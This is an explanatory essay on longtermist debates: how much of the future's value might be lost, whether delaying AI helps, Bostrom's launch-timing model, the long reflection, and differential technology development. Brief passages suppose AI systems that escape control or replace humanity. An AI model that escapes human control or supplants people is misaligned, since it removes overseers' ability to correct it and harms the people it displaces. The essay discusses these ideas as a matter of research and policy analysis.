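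One of his reasons was that, on a plausible view, the future's value depends largely on how much of the universe ends up with people who will put it to the best use, which depends on how much they save compared with everyone else. Small differences in saving can compound into enormous differences in wealth. Suppose two communities start equally rich, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other saves a little less and grows by 2.7 per cent. After a thousand years, the first is about 18 times as rich as the second. If the second community had the better values, saving too little would have prevented most of what those values could have achieved.

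A related mistake that Moorhouse and MacAskill list is giving later years less weight simply because they are later. For example, a society that values each year 2 per cent less than the year before might have the option of making next year better by 100 units and every year from two centuries onwards worse by 50. It would count those later losses as only about 44 units in total, so it would accept. Over a million years, the actual loss would be about 50 million units.

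Dai also said he could easily imagine changing his own division of resources by more than 10 per cent because of philosophical arguments alone. Another commenter asked whether he meant an expected loss of 10 per cent or only a possible one. Moving a tenth of a budget need not change the result by a tenth. A farmer who gives 50 of his 100 hours to wheat, when 60 would be ideal, may lose only 2 or 3 per cent of his income. Dai thought he could probably defend an expected loss above 10 per cent, but doing so would take a lot of work and require him to reveal private details about his doubts and finances. He therefore claimed only that the loss reaches 10 per cent in some plausible scenarios.

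Christiano found a 10 per cent loss implausible. The right division also depends on facts and on bargaining, and the issue is only one of a very large number of things that determine how well the future goes. If each question like this lost a tenth of the future's value, hardly any would remain. Fifty of them would leave 0.9^50, or about half a per cent. He concluded that the "less brittle parts of your mixture should dominate".

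Dai asked what this meant. Christiano seems to have had in mind someone who gives some weight to several views of what is valuable. Suppose she gives equal weight to a fragile view, on which people will keep only 0.5 per cent of the possible value, and a sturdier one, on which they will keep 80 per cent. A policy that increases the value kept by a tenth on both views adds 0.05 percentage points on the fragile view and 8 on the sturdier one. Nearly all the good she can expect to do comes from the sturdier view, so she should mostly act on it.

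But this comparison assumes that the best possible future is worth the same on both views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. In their example, astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the part of the universe humans could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who believed that value grows with the amount of space used well would then have judged the best possible future to be more than a billion times better than before. If she had scored that future at 100 per cent on every view, the discovery would have forced her to give this view less than a billionth of its former influence on ordinary decisions, although she had learned nothing about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think more may be at stake on some of the fragile views, though they say such comparisons are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

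### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill arrive at much larger losses than Christiano. In their simplest model, a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, and its value is the product of the scores:

value = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures* lists six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. We can imagine that they measure a society's happiness, freedom, treatment of digital minds, knowledge, peace and variety. The average is 0.78, and a visitor who never met a digital mind would think the society magnificent. But if the future's value is the product of the scores, it is only 0.021, so about 98 per cent of the possible value has been lost. Treating digital minds well enough to raise the third score to 0.95 would raise the product to 0.67, whereas the average would rise only from 0.78 to 0.94.

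Moorhouse and MacAskill then suppose that each score is random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product halves with each extra factor, so with five factors it is about 0.03. A future that does better than three quarters of the others reaches only 0.034, and one that beats 999 out of 1,000 reaches about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the value of the best future people could realistically hope for, only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach at least half that value.

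To explain why value might work this way, they describe a person who has good relationships and plenty of money but lives with chronic pain. The pain alone can bring her wellbeing much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of someone whose life is going well in every respect. The example suggests that good things depend on one another, but it is weaker support for strict multiplication, because few people would say that she has only 3 per cent of the wellbeing she could have had.

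### If a good future is easy to reach

On an easygoing view, the losses could be much smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill give illustrative values to the happy world of a hundred billion people, in which hardly anyone suffers. If value has a ceiling that a fairly small civilisation can approach, they score that world at 0.8, a loss of 20 per cent. If value has no ceiling, they score the same world at 0.0001, a loss of 99.99 per cent.

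The second score is so low because the happy world leaves nearly all of space unused. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, then even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

A ceiling on value helps much less if good and bad things have separate ceilings. If the two ceilings are the same size and one happy solar system gets halfway to the ceiling on good, then one solar system full of misery gets halfway to the ceiling on bad. That would remove half of the achievable value, even though one solar system has only about one part in 10²² of the resources of a civilisation that covers every star within reach.

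The view that remains easygoing subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of misery could then cancel out, so adding a single happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. The view that value has no ceiling also has strange results. It implies that someone should give up a guaranteed happy world for a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, which Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge can seem fanatical.

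They also suspect that good futures look closer than they are. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their standards once they have it. But people can also set their standards too high, and someone who would give up the happy world for a small chance at a better one may have done so.

### Objections to the product model

The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* finds the argument of the series surprisingly robust but calls it a major mistake to limit scores to between 0 and 1, because no future can then be worse than extinction. People might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or create digital minds that live in misery. Anything that makes humanity more powerful could therefore do harm, a possibility the model excludes.

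The objection is correct, and allowing negative scores would not fix the model. If a future scored −0.8 for its treatment of animals and −0.9 for its treatment of digital minds, multiplying the two would give +0.72. Moorhouse and MacAskill do give terrible futures negative values elsewhere in the essay. But their model can only describe how people fall short of a good future, so its average of 0.03 may be too optimistic.

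The post also argues that MacAskill understates what follows from his reasoning. If value depends on hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only about 10⁻²⁰ of what is possible, and improving the future would be astronomically more important than making sure humanity survives. About 66 random factors would be enough to bring the average that low.

With so many factors, however, it is very hard to do any good. Someone who devotes her life to one factor and gets it exactly right will on average double the future's value, from 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If there are five factors and society already has the other four right, the same work raises the value from 0.5 to 1. When the factors multiply, people therefore have a strong reason to work on value questions only if there are few such questions, or if others will answer most of the rest.

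The low average also depends on the factors being independent. They may not be, because a society that takes the suffering of chickens seriously will probably be quicker to take digital minds seriously. If all five scores were always equal, the expected product would be one sixth, about 0.17, instead of 0.03. As with Williams's list of possible moral catastrophes, the expected loss is smaller if mistakes tend to occur together.

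Random scores also describe a world in which nobody is trying to get the answers right. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet planes are common because engineers wanted to build them. Similarly, people might reach a mostly great future even if it is a very small target, as long as enough of them aim at it or can trade with those who don't.

Considerations like these led MacAskill to revise his own estimate. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10 per cent, and after more analysis settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These revisions came from rethinking the arguments, not from new measurements.

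All these figures are guesses, and they are most useful for finding out which assumptions make a large difference. Even the number of factors depends partly on how we describe the world. Counting the treatment of animals as one random factor halves the expected value of the future, while counting chickens, fish and wild animals separately cuts it to an eighth, even though the animals are no worse off.

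## Would more time help, and what would it cost?

People might lose less of the future's value if they had longer to think before the technology arrived. But slowing everything down equally wouldn't help. As in the example of the medieval AI, the outcome depends on how much people come to understand for each step in technology, and that stays the same if philosophy slows down as much as engineering.

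Christiano has used this point against the popular view that progress must be good for the distant future because it has made life so much better. He accepts that faster progress does enormous good for people over the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But if the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been more pleasant, and everything after it would have happened a hundred years sooner. Nearly everything that could permanently change human affairs comes from technology, so faster progress brings the dangers forward almost as much as the solutions.

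A few dangers, such as an asteroid impact, would come at the same time however fast technology advances. A more advanced civilisation would have a better chance of deflecting an asteroid. Christiano puts the combined chance of natural disasters of this kind and a visit from aliens at less than 0.01 per cent a year, or less than 1 per cent over a century.

### Wealth and the speed of growth

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik distinguishes how rich the world is from how fast it is growing. Hardly anyone disputes that a richer world has more time and education for reflection, but it is an open question whether people gain more wisdom from each extra unit of wealth when growth is slower.

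Suppose each doubling of the economy gives people 10 points of wisdom, because they can afford better schools and have less reason to fight. Suppose each decade also gives them one point, because children grow up with new ideas and everyone sees how earlier decisions turned out. At 4 per cent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 18 years and people gain about 12 points. At 1 per cent, it doubles in about 70 years and they gain 17. A country that grew more slowly would therefore be wiser when it reached the same level of wealth.

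Fast growth may also make people more tolerant, because workers can earn more without anyone else earning less. If the economy stagnates, a worker can gain only at someone else's expense, and he may vote for a politician who promises to take money from foreigners. Tomasik attributes an argument like this to the investor Peter Thiel, and cites Carl Shulman's observation that rising incomes tend to go with liberal values, stable democracy and peace.

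Tomasik replies that tolerance could rise faster in a fast-growing country and still end up lower when AI arrives. If doubling the growth rate halves the time until AI but makes tolerance rise only one and a half times as fast, tolerance will gain three quarters as much before AI arrives. But slow growth could lead to wars, and a war could start an arms race in AI, so a poorer world might get the technology sooner. He finds the overall effect of economic growth unclear.

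*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) mentions another argument for speed, from a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Humanity may be in a dangerous period in which it can build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If the chance of destruction is 0.5 per cent a year, the total risk is about 39 per cent over a hundred years and 22 per cent over fifty. Shortening the period reduces the total risk if the danger builds up with each year. But if the danger comes with each new invention, as Christiano supposes, people who hurry meet the same dangers in less time. The risk from badly chosen aims seems closer to Christiano's case, since nobody can impose such aims on other galaxies until somebody has invented the means.

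### Do the returns to delay rise or fall?

A delay that slowed AI but not philosophy would let people understand more about questions of value by the time each advance in technology arrived. MacAskill and Dai both favour such a delay, but they disagree about how the benefit changes as the delay gets longer.

MacAskill expects the first months of extra time to matter most. He thinks that stretching AI's period of rapid self-improvement from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty. Researchers usually solve the easiest parts of a problem first, and more time adds nothing once a problem is completely solved. Even a short delay also makes it less likely that events take everyone by surprise.

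Dai thinks longer delays may be worth more than this suggests, because several problems may all need solving before the future can go very well. He illustrates this with a formula for the chance of solving one problem after a delay of x:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

He doesn't give a unit, but x makes most sense as a number of years. With no delay, the chance of solving a problem is one half, and every ten years of delay halves the remaining chance of failure. If there are four such independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is f(x) to the power of 4.

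| Delay in years | One problem | All of four problems | All of ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% | 52% |

With one problem, each decade helps half as much as the one before. With four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first (27 percentage points compared with 25), and the third adds less than either. With ten problems, which goes beyond Dai's example, the first decade adds very little and the third adds the most. A government that tried a ten-year pause might then conclude that pausing was useless, when a longer pause would have helped much more.

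All this assumes that partial success is worth little. But if people work out how to treat animals and not digital minds, the animals still benefit. If the benefits of solving each problem add up, the returns diminish from the start, as MacAskill expects. The disagreement is partly about whether the factors that make a future good multiply or add.

Dai gives two other reasons why returns might rise. A long pause would leave time for people with artificially enhanced intelligence to grow up and join the work, and each new generation could speed it up. Humanity might also reach a point where it understands the situation well enough to choose a sensible policy on AI, and the last bit of time before that point would then be very valuable. Neither effect would help much in a six-month pause.

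### Ten thousand years of thinking

The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection, associated mainly with Ord and MacAskill, in which humanity makes itself safe and then works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* takes its description of the idea from the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait. Ord has suggested a length of centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

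*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical forum post, quotes MacAskill's fullest account of the long reflection. In it, people first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what matters. They can move fairly freely between societies with different ways of life, since migration gives some evidence of which societies are better. No society is allowed to become strong enough to conquer the others. MacAskill considers 10,000 years a trivial delay because humanity may last for billions.

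The safety requirement has to be strict. Even a risk at Christiano's ceiling of 0.01 per cent a year would have a 63 per cent chance of ending a reflection meant to last 10,000 years.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that people could keep the world from changing too much during a long reflection. Many small choices, such as how many children to have or where to live, can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require coordination so strong and intrusive that Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block it forever, causing the kind of lock-in that the reflection was meant to avoid.

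A defender could allow every change that people could in principle undo, but somebody would still have to decide how expensive a reversal may be. With enough money and cooperation, people could undo almost anything short of extinction.

*The Great Stagnation* post argues that the greater danger is that people would get worse at thinking. A tribe with false beliefs about hunting goes hungry, and a company that misunderstands its customers goes bankrupt. Without war or growth, fewer mistakes would be punished this way, so ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or make the believer look good. People who can't get richer by producing more will also compete for a larger share of what exists and make up moral arguments for why they deserve it. The post acknowledges that the proposal clearly rules out only settling space, and that a harsh limit on growth is the post's own interpretation.

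This criticism is stronger for facts than for values. A slave trader who went bankrupt had probably misjudged prices or the weather, while other traders who were just as wrong about whether slaves mattered made fortunes. Still, people who have to face facts at work may learn habits of careful reasoning that they can also use in ethics.

A reader of the post points out that many altruists formed their values from something like desperation about the state of the world. If humanity solves its urgent problems before reflecting, people may end up with different values. Someone born three thousand years after the last factory farm closed might find it hard to care what settlers do to animals on other planets. But leaving factory farming in place would be far worse for the animals. If farms continued to kill land animals at the 2024 rate, they would kill about 880 trillion in 10,000 years.

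Dai argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that the idea of a long reflection wrongly suggests that people mainly lack time. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. Correcting these flaws would take a very long time and might never succeed. His main reason for hope is that humans seem to have made progress on them over many centuries, though nobody knows how.

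In reply, Ord said he saw this as part of the same project. He wants the messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society to continue, and would be cautious about formalising it, because a formal process could more easily get stuck. But in Ord's book, humanity becomes safe first and reflects afterwards, whereas Dai thinks people will not be safe until they have corrected most of their flaws, because an overconfident generation could declare the reflection finished. If Dai is right, the reflection would have to begin before humanity is safe.

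### Some questions appear only in use

People can't reflect in advance on a question they haven't thought to ask. Before hospitals had ventilators, for example, hardly anyone needed to know whether a person with a dead brain and a beating heart was still alive.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see those effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

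Lawmakers might learn more about how to treat digital minds from one year with a few hundred of them than from twenty years of discussing imaginary ones, but a company may have sold a billion before that year is over. Collingridge recommended trial and error at the pace people can learn, in which many people make decisions separately, designs stay flexible, and each step is small enough that a mistake does little harm. For example, a city could admit a thousand digital workers and watch what happens for five years before admitting more.

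Trial and error doesn't work for choices where the first mistake is permanent, such as sending out probes to claim every galaxy within reach. For most other choices, the best time to wait may be after the technology exists but before many people depend on it.

### What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence might find cures for nearly all of these, so delaying it by a year could deny some 62 million people the chance of a much longer life. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

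His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

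(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also launch later, after making the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, p is the initial risk and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety researchers remove each year. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to wait is

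t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. Here are some delays that follow from the formula:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
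| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Nobody needs to wait long if researchers reduce the risk very quickly, and if they reduce it very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The formula also gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting, whatever the initial risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, they should launch once it falls to about 19 per cent. If it halves every year, they should wait until it is about 3 per cent.

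Several of Bostrom's extensions to the model favour more caution. Someone who values each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before gains much less from living 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, this discounting alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to about 44 per cent, although the acceptable risk rises again to about 72 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good. Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, so Bostrom counts each extra year for less than the last.

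He also expects safety research to advance fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can study the system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing the system. Developers don't need to fix a launch date in advance if they can test the system. In his model, a system with an 80 per cent risk passes one safety test in five, while a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine in ten, so developers can launch after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures.

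The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone aged 85 may not survive a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch. But far fewer people would die during a delay if a treatment that stopped most ageing were about to arrive without superintelligence. He calculates that if deaths from ageing were going to fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay could do less harm than a ten-year delay does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, although a high chance of one would change his results considerably.

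### Beings the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive. Bostrom considers that people care about one another, but thinks this makes little difference overall because young and old people care about each other. Häggström, however, cares about future generations, and Bostrom's calculation leaves this preference out. Häggström also thinks ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but a model of what is good for people should presumably account for what they would agree to.

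Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote would give some say to the farmer in Malawi who can't influence an American company, but it would give no say to animals.

Bostrom says he chose this narrow perspective deliberately. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse it all things considered, but that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament" of different views. He had also planned to study the best timing for all possible future people, but according to a note in the online version, he left this out to save space and might never do it. Häggström worries that policymakers will remember the paper's conclusion but forget that it depends on this narrow perspective.

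The model also rests on the assumption that a launch which doesn't kill everyone will help everyone. Suppose instead that it succeeds technically, but its owners give the new medicine to only one person in ten. Average life expectancy would then be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. A launch would still raise the average at any risk below about 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would face that risk without any gain in life expectancy.

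Delay is much easier to justify if future people count. Bostrom says his paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. The title refers to the enormous number of good lives that people fail to create while they postpone settling space. But if a good future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years loses only a hundred-thousandth of it, so the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than 0.001 percentage points. The same delay would leave everyone alive today to die without the new medicine.

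Waiting has its own dangers even from this perspective. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other risks that build up before the launch. If those other risks have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, waiting is worthwhile only while a year's work raises the chance of a safe launch by more than roughly 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

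The case for delaying AI is less clear if digital minds count morally. An asteroid that kills everyone leaves nobody to build a good future, but AI systems that replace humanity might build a civilisation of their own. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that if those systems can be conscious, an impartial utilitarian has no automatic reason to prefer a human future to theirs, and that many supporters of delay really want to protect the human species. The post allows that a utilitarian could still favour delay if the AI systems had no experiences or caused immense suffering. A critic replied that the post gives no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. The author thinks we don't know enough to say either way and recommends suspending judgement. But replacing humanity can't be undone, so someone who doesn't know whether the successors would feel anything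 has a reason to find out first.

Whether delay helps farmed animals depends on what the owners of the technology would do with it. People kill about 1,400 land animals for each human who dies of any cause. If superintelligence would soon replace meat with something cheaper, each year of delay means tens of billions more animals are killed. If its owners would use it to build more efficient farms and take them to other planets, delay spares far more animals than it harms.

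### If only the careful slow down

All these calculations assume that somebody can set one date for the whole world. Tomasik warns that people who stop to think are less likely to win if those pursuing fast breakthroughs keep going. His example is the United States slowing down while China does not. Writing between 2013 and 2015, he thought this could make the future slightly worse, because he considered China more authoritarian and less concerned about animals. But he expected this effect to be small compared with the benefit of slower technology worldwide. Most inventions cross borders, China might catch up in humane concern within decades, and slower American work on weapons would put less pressure on other countries to keep up.

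A developer that is ahead can pause alone for a limited time. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. A company with a six-month lead could spend four months investigating whether its digital workers suffer and still launch first, but if the investigation took eight months, a rival that had never looked into the question would launch before it.

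The careful company could share whatever it has learned about safety with its rival, so that the rival's launch is less likely to kill everyone. Binder points out that this may not reduce the overall risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival will take bigger risks than is good for humanity. A rival that would have held back at a 60 per cent risk of disaster might go ahead once the shared methods had cut the risk to 20 per cent.

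## Can development be slowed or put in a better order?

A careful company that can't risk pausing can still choose what to build first. For example, it could finish its digital workers only after it has finished a tool that helps legislators think about digital minds. Governments can make similar choices with their research budgets. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces this idea to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. They hoped that better defences would make aggressive war impractical.

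### Changing the order

Differential progress means speeding up work that lowers risk or adds understanding relative to work that adds power. Bostrom proposed the technological version in 2002 because he thought bans would probably not stop everyone from building a technology that promised large profits. A few violations are tolerable when a ban covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal when it covers tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and in what order. Bostrom wanted researchers to develop vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons spread.

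Order can matter even if people eventually invent everything. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a method for people who fund or regulate research. They start from a particular risk, look for other technologies that make it larger or smaller, and ask whether anybody can change when these arrive. A technology that reduces the risk may be a safety feature of the risky technology, such as equipment that captures a power station's carbon. It may also be a separate defence, such as a vaccine, or a substitute that does the same job with less danger.

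Solar power is an encouraging precedent for substitutes. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles. After ten doublings, a module costs about 11 per cent of its original price (0.8^10). Governments that bought panels early, when they were expensive, therefore helped the price fall sooner for everybody.

Speeding something up also takes less agreement than stopping it. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build a dangerous device, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Now suppose 20 foundations could each fund a useful safeguard, and each has a 20 per cent chance of recognising its value. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 per cent. Sandberg uses this asymmetry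 to argue for putting more effort into safeguards than into bans.

Safeguards work better if they come early. In the 1960s, the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. Sandberg reports that the military resented the locks and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A company that has already sold a billion digital workers might similarly resist new rules about their welfare.

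To make progress on questions such as whether a digital worker may own property, people would have to develop ideas and institutions sooner. Vaccines and locks don't help answer such questions. EA Forum's *Differential progress* notes that Bostrom later used "technology" broadly enough to include institutional designs, ideologies and concepts. In this sense, a good legal theory of digital minds is also a technology that can arrive too late.

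Ideas are much harder to steer than solar panels, though. Sandberg thinks a technological fix is more likely to work if people can judge the result by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. Seat belts meet this condition because a ministry can count the drivers they save. If a foundation pays ten moral philosophers, it has no way to count the injustices they prevented, and its trustees may disagree about which of the ten made things better. Sandberg gives human enhancement as an example of a technology that is hard to evaluate because people disagree about values. Differential progress is therefore least effective for value questions, which is where people worried about this risk most need it.

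### Tools for thinking, and cleverer people

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists AI tools that could be developed sooner, including ones for forecasting, moral reflection, negotiating agreements and checking that everyone keeps them. Companies will build many of these anyway, so extra effort is unlikely to bring them forward by decades. It may gain a few weeks or months for the most profitable tools, and could gain years for others. But while AI is improving quickly, a few months can change which of two inventions arrives first. If digital workers were due to go on sale in March 2029 and a good AI adviser on their moral status that September, a charity that brought the adviser forward by seven months would let parliaments consult it before the workers went on sale.

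Researchers can use fairly ordinary methods, such as collecting examples of bad decisions for a model to learn from, writing tests that developers will compete on, building a usable interface, or persuading a company to devote computing power to the problem. Forethought suggests that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

In one modest but useful example, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl used language models to go through 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI. The models picked out 6,059 positions and recorded whether each author argued for or against them. Noichl then drew a map that placed articles close together if they discussed similar things, and separated groups that took opposite sides. In 2024, he doubted that AI systems would soon write interesting philosophy themselves, though newer models may have made that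 judgement out of date. Even if they can't, a legislator could use a map like his to find the main objections to a bill on digital workers in an afternoon, though she would still have to decide which objections were good.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting a narrow range of AI development while encouraging other kinds. Only an international project would be allowed to use very large amounts of computing power to train AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. Companies could still build and sell other AI, which would give them less reason to cheat. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage what the proposal calls "artificial wisdom", including AI for ethical deliberation.

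The proposal singles out AI research because automating it could make other technologies arrive too fast and turn a small lead into dominance. If the restriction worked, people would gain time for value questions and keep the tools that help them think. But a reader asked where the line between permitted and forbidden AI would be, and that has become harder to answer. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work. A rule against AI that meaningfully automates research might now cover systems that companies already use every day. Outsiders could also retrain a permitted model to give it a forbidden ability.

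Some people would rather make the humans who have to decide more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. It accepts that people may reasonably fear a power grab. *FAQ*, a forum post on editing the human germline, says that such editing is probably the best way to make people much more intelligent, and that a very common objection is that AI will come first.

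The objection is strong unless somebody also delays AI, because a child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee good aims, in humans or in machines. A few hundred geniuses might recognize every bad argument about animals, or they might just be better than everyone else at getting what they want. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns that enhancing intelligence might help against an AI system that has escaped control but might also create new opportunities for misuse.

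Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests encouraging the social sciences, a liberal education and familiarity with other ways of life. He notes that education advances technology as well as wisdom, so he prefers courses that combine science with philosophy. He guesses that direct work on the philosophical questions raised by AI does more good per dollar than these measures, though he doubts that the difference is vast.

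### What to hold back

Tomasik would also slow progress in computer hardware and artificial consciousness. His reasons for slowing hardware come mostly from Bostrom. Cheaper computing power brings general AI closer, lets more groups join the race, and may favour AI systems that rely on brute force and are hard to understand.

Computing power can also keep growing during a pause in AI training. Suppose governments stop all large training runs for three years, but chip factories keep producing and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse gave for running models. When training resumes, developers would have about 16 times as much computing power as before (2.5³ ≈ 15.6). Several years' worth of progress may then follow quickly, so a pause that doesn't cover chip production could leave people very little time to react once it ends.

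Tomasik opposes work on artificial consciousness because he wants society to become wiser and more humane before anyone creates digital beings that can suffer. Steve Grand, who has tried to build artificial creatures that have some imagination, defended his work by saying that it makes people ask what consciousness is and who has it. Tomasik replies that this kind of reasoning can justify any speed, since going slowly gives us more time to think and going fast makes people take the problem seriously sooner. He also believes that existing technical work gives philosophers plenty to discuss.

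Grand has a point, since some questions arise only once a technology is in use. But this justifies a laboratory keeping three very simple creatures, not a company selling millions of them.

### Which side does a technology help?

Choosing which technologies to speed up or slow down depends on knowing what they will do. The main objection in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) is that well-informed people often disagree about whether an invention is defensive. A shield against nuclear missiles could make its owner more willing to strike first, even though it looks purely defensive. Bostrom has warned against forms of climate engineering that would let individuals change the climate on their own, while others count climate engineering among the defences against global warming. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has it and denies it to everyone else.

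Bostrom's 2002 list shows how opinions change. He wanted superintelligence early, partly to help people develop defences against tiny self-copying machines. He also recommended surveillance to make necessary rules easier to enforce. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as a safety measure, although he finds it plausible that we may need it for defence. He expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

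People have wrongly predicted the effects of new technology before. Sandberg recounts that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to build a stealth bomber.

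AI raises the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that find software weaknesses, which can then be either repaired or exploited. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. For much the same reason, Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on faster defences. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI could speed up research without speeding up the human institutions that have to respond. Lawmakers in a hurry might then pass rules that are too broad or unenforceable, though fast progress might also persuade them to finally act.

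The tools for thinking have this problem too. A program that finds agreements between hostile groups could help the homebodies and the settlers divide the galaxies, but it could also help generals agree on a coup. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding promises could lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them. Deciding whether such a tool is protective may itself require answering a question of value. For example, people who think a government deserves to stay in power will probably see its surveillance as a defence, while its opponents will see it as an attack.

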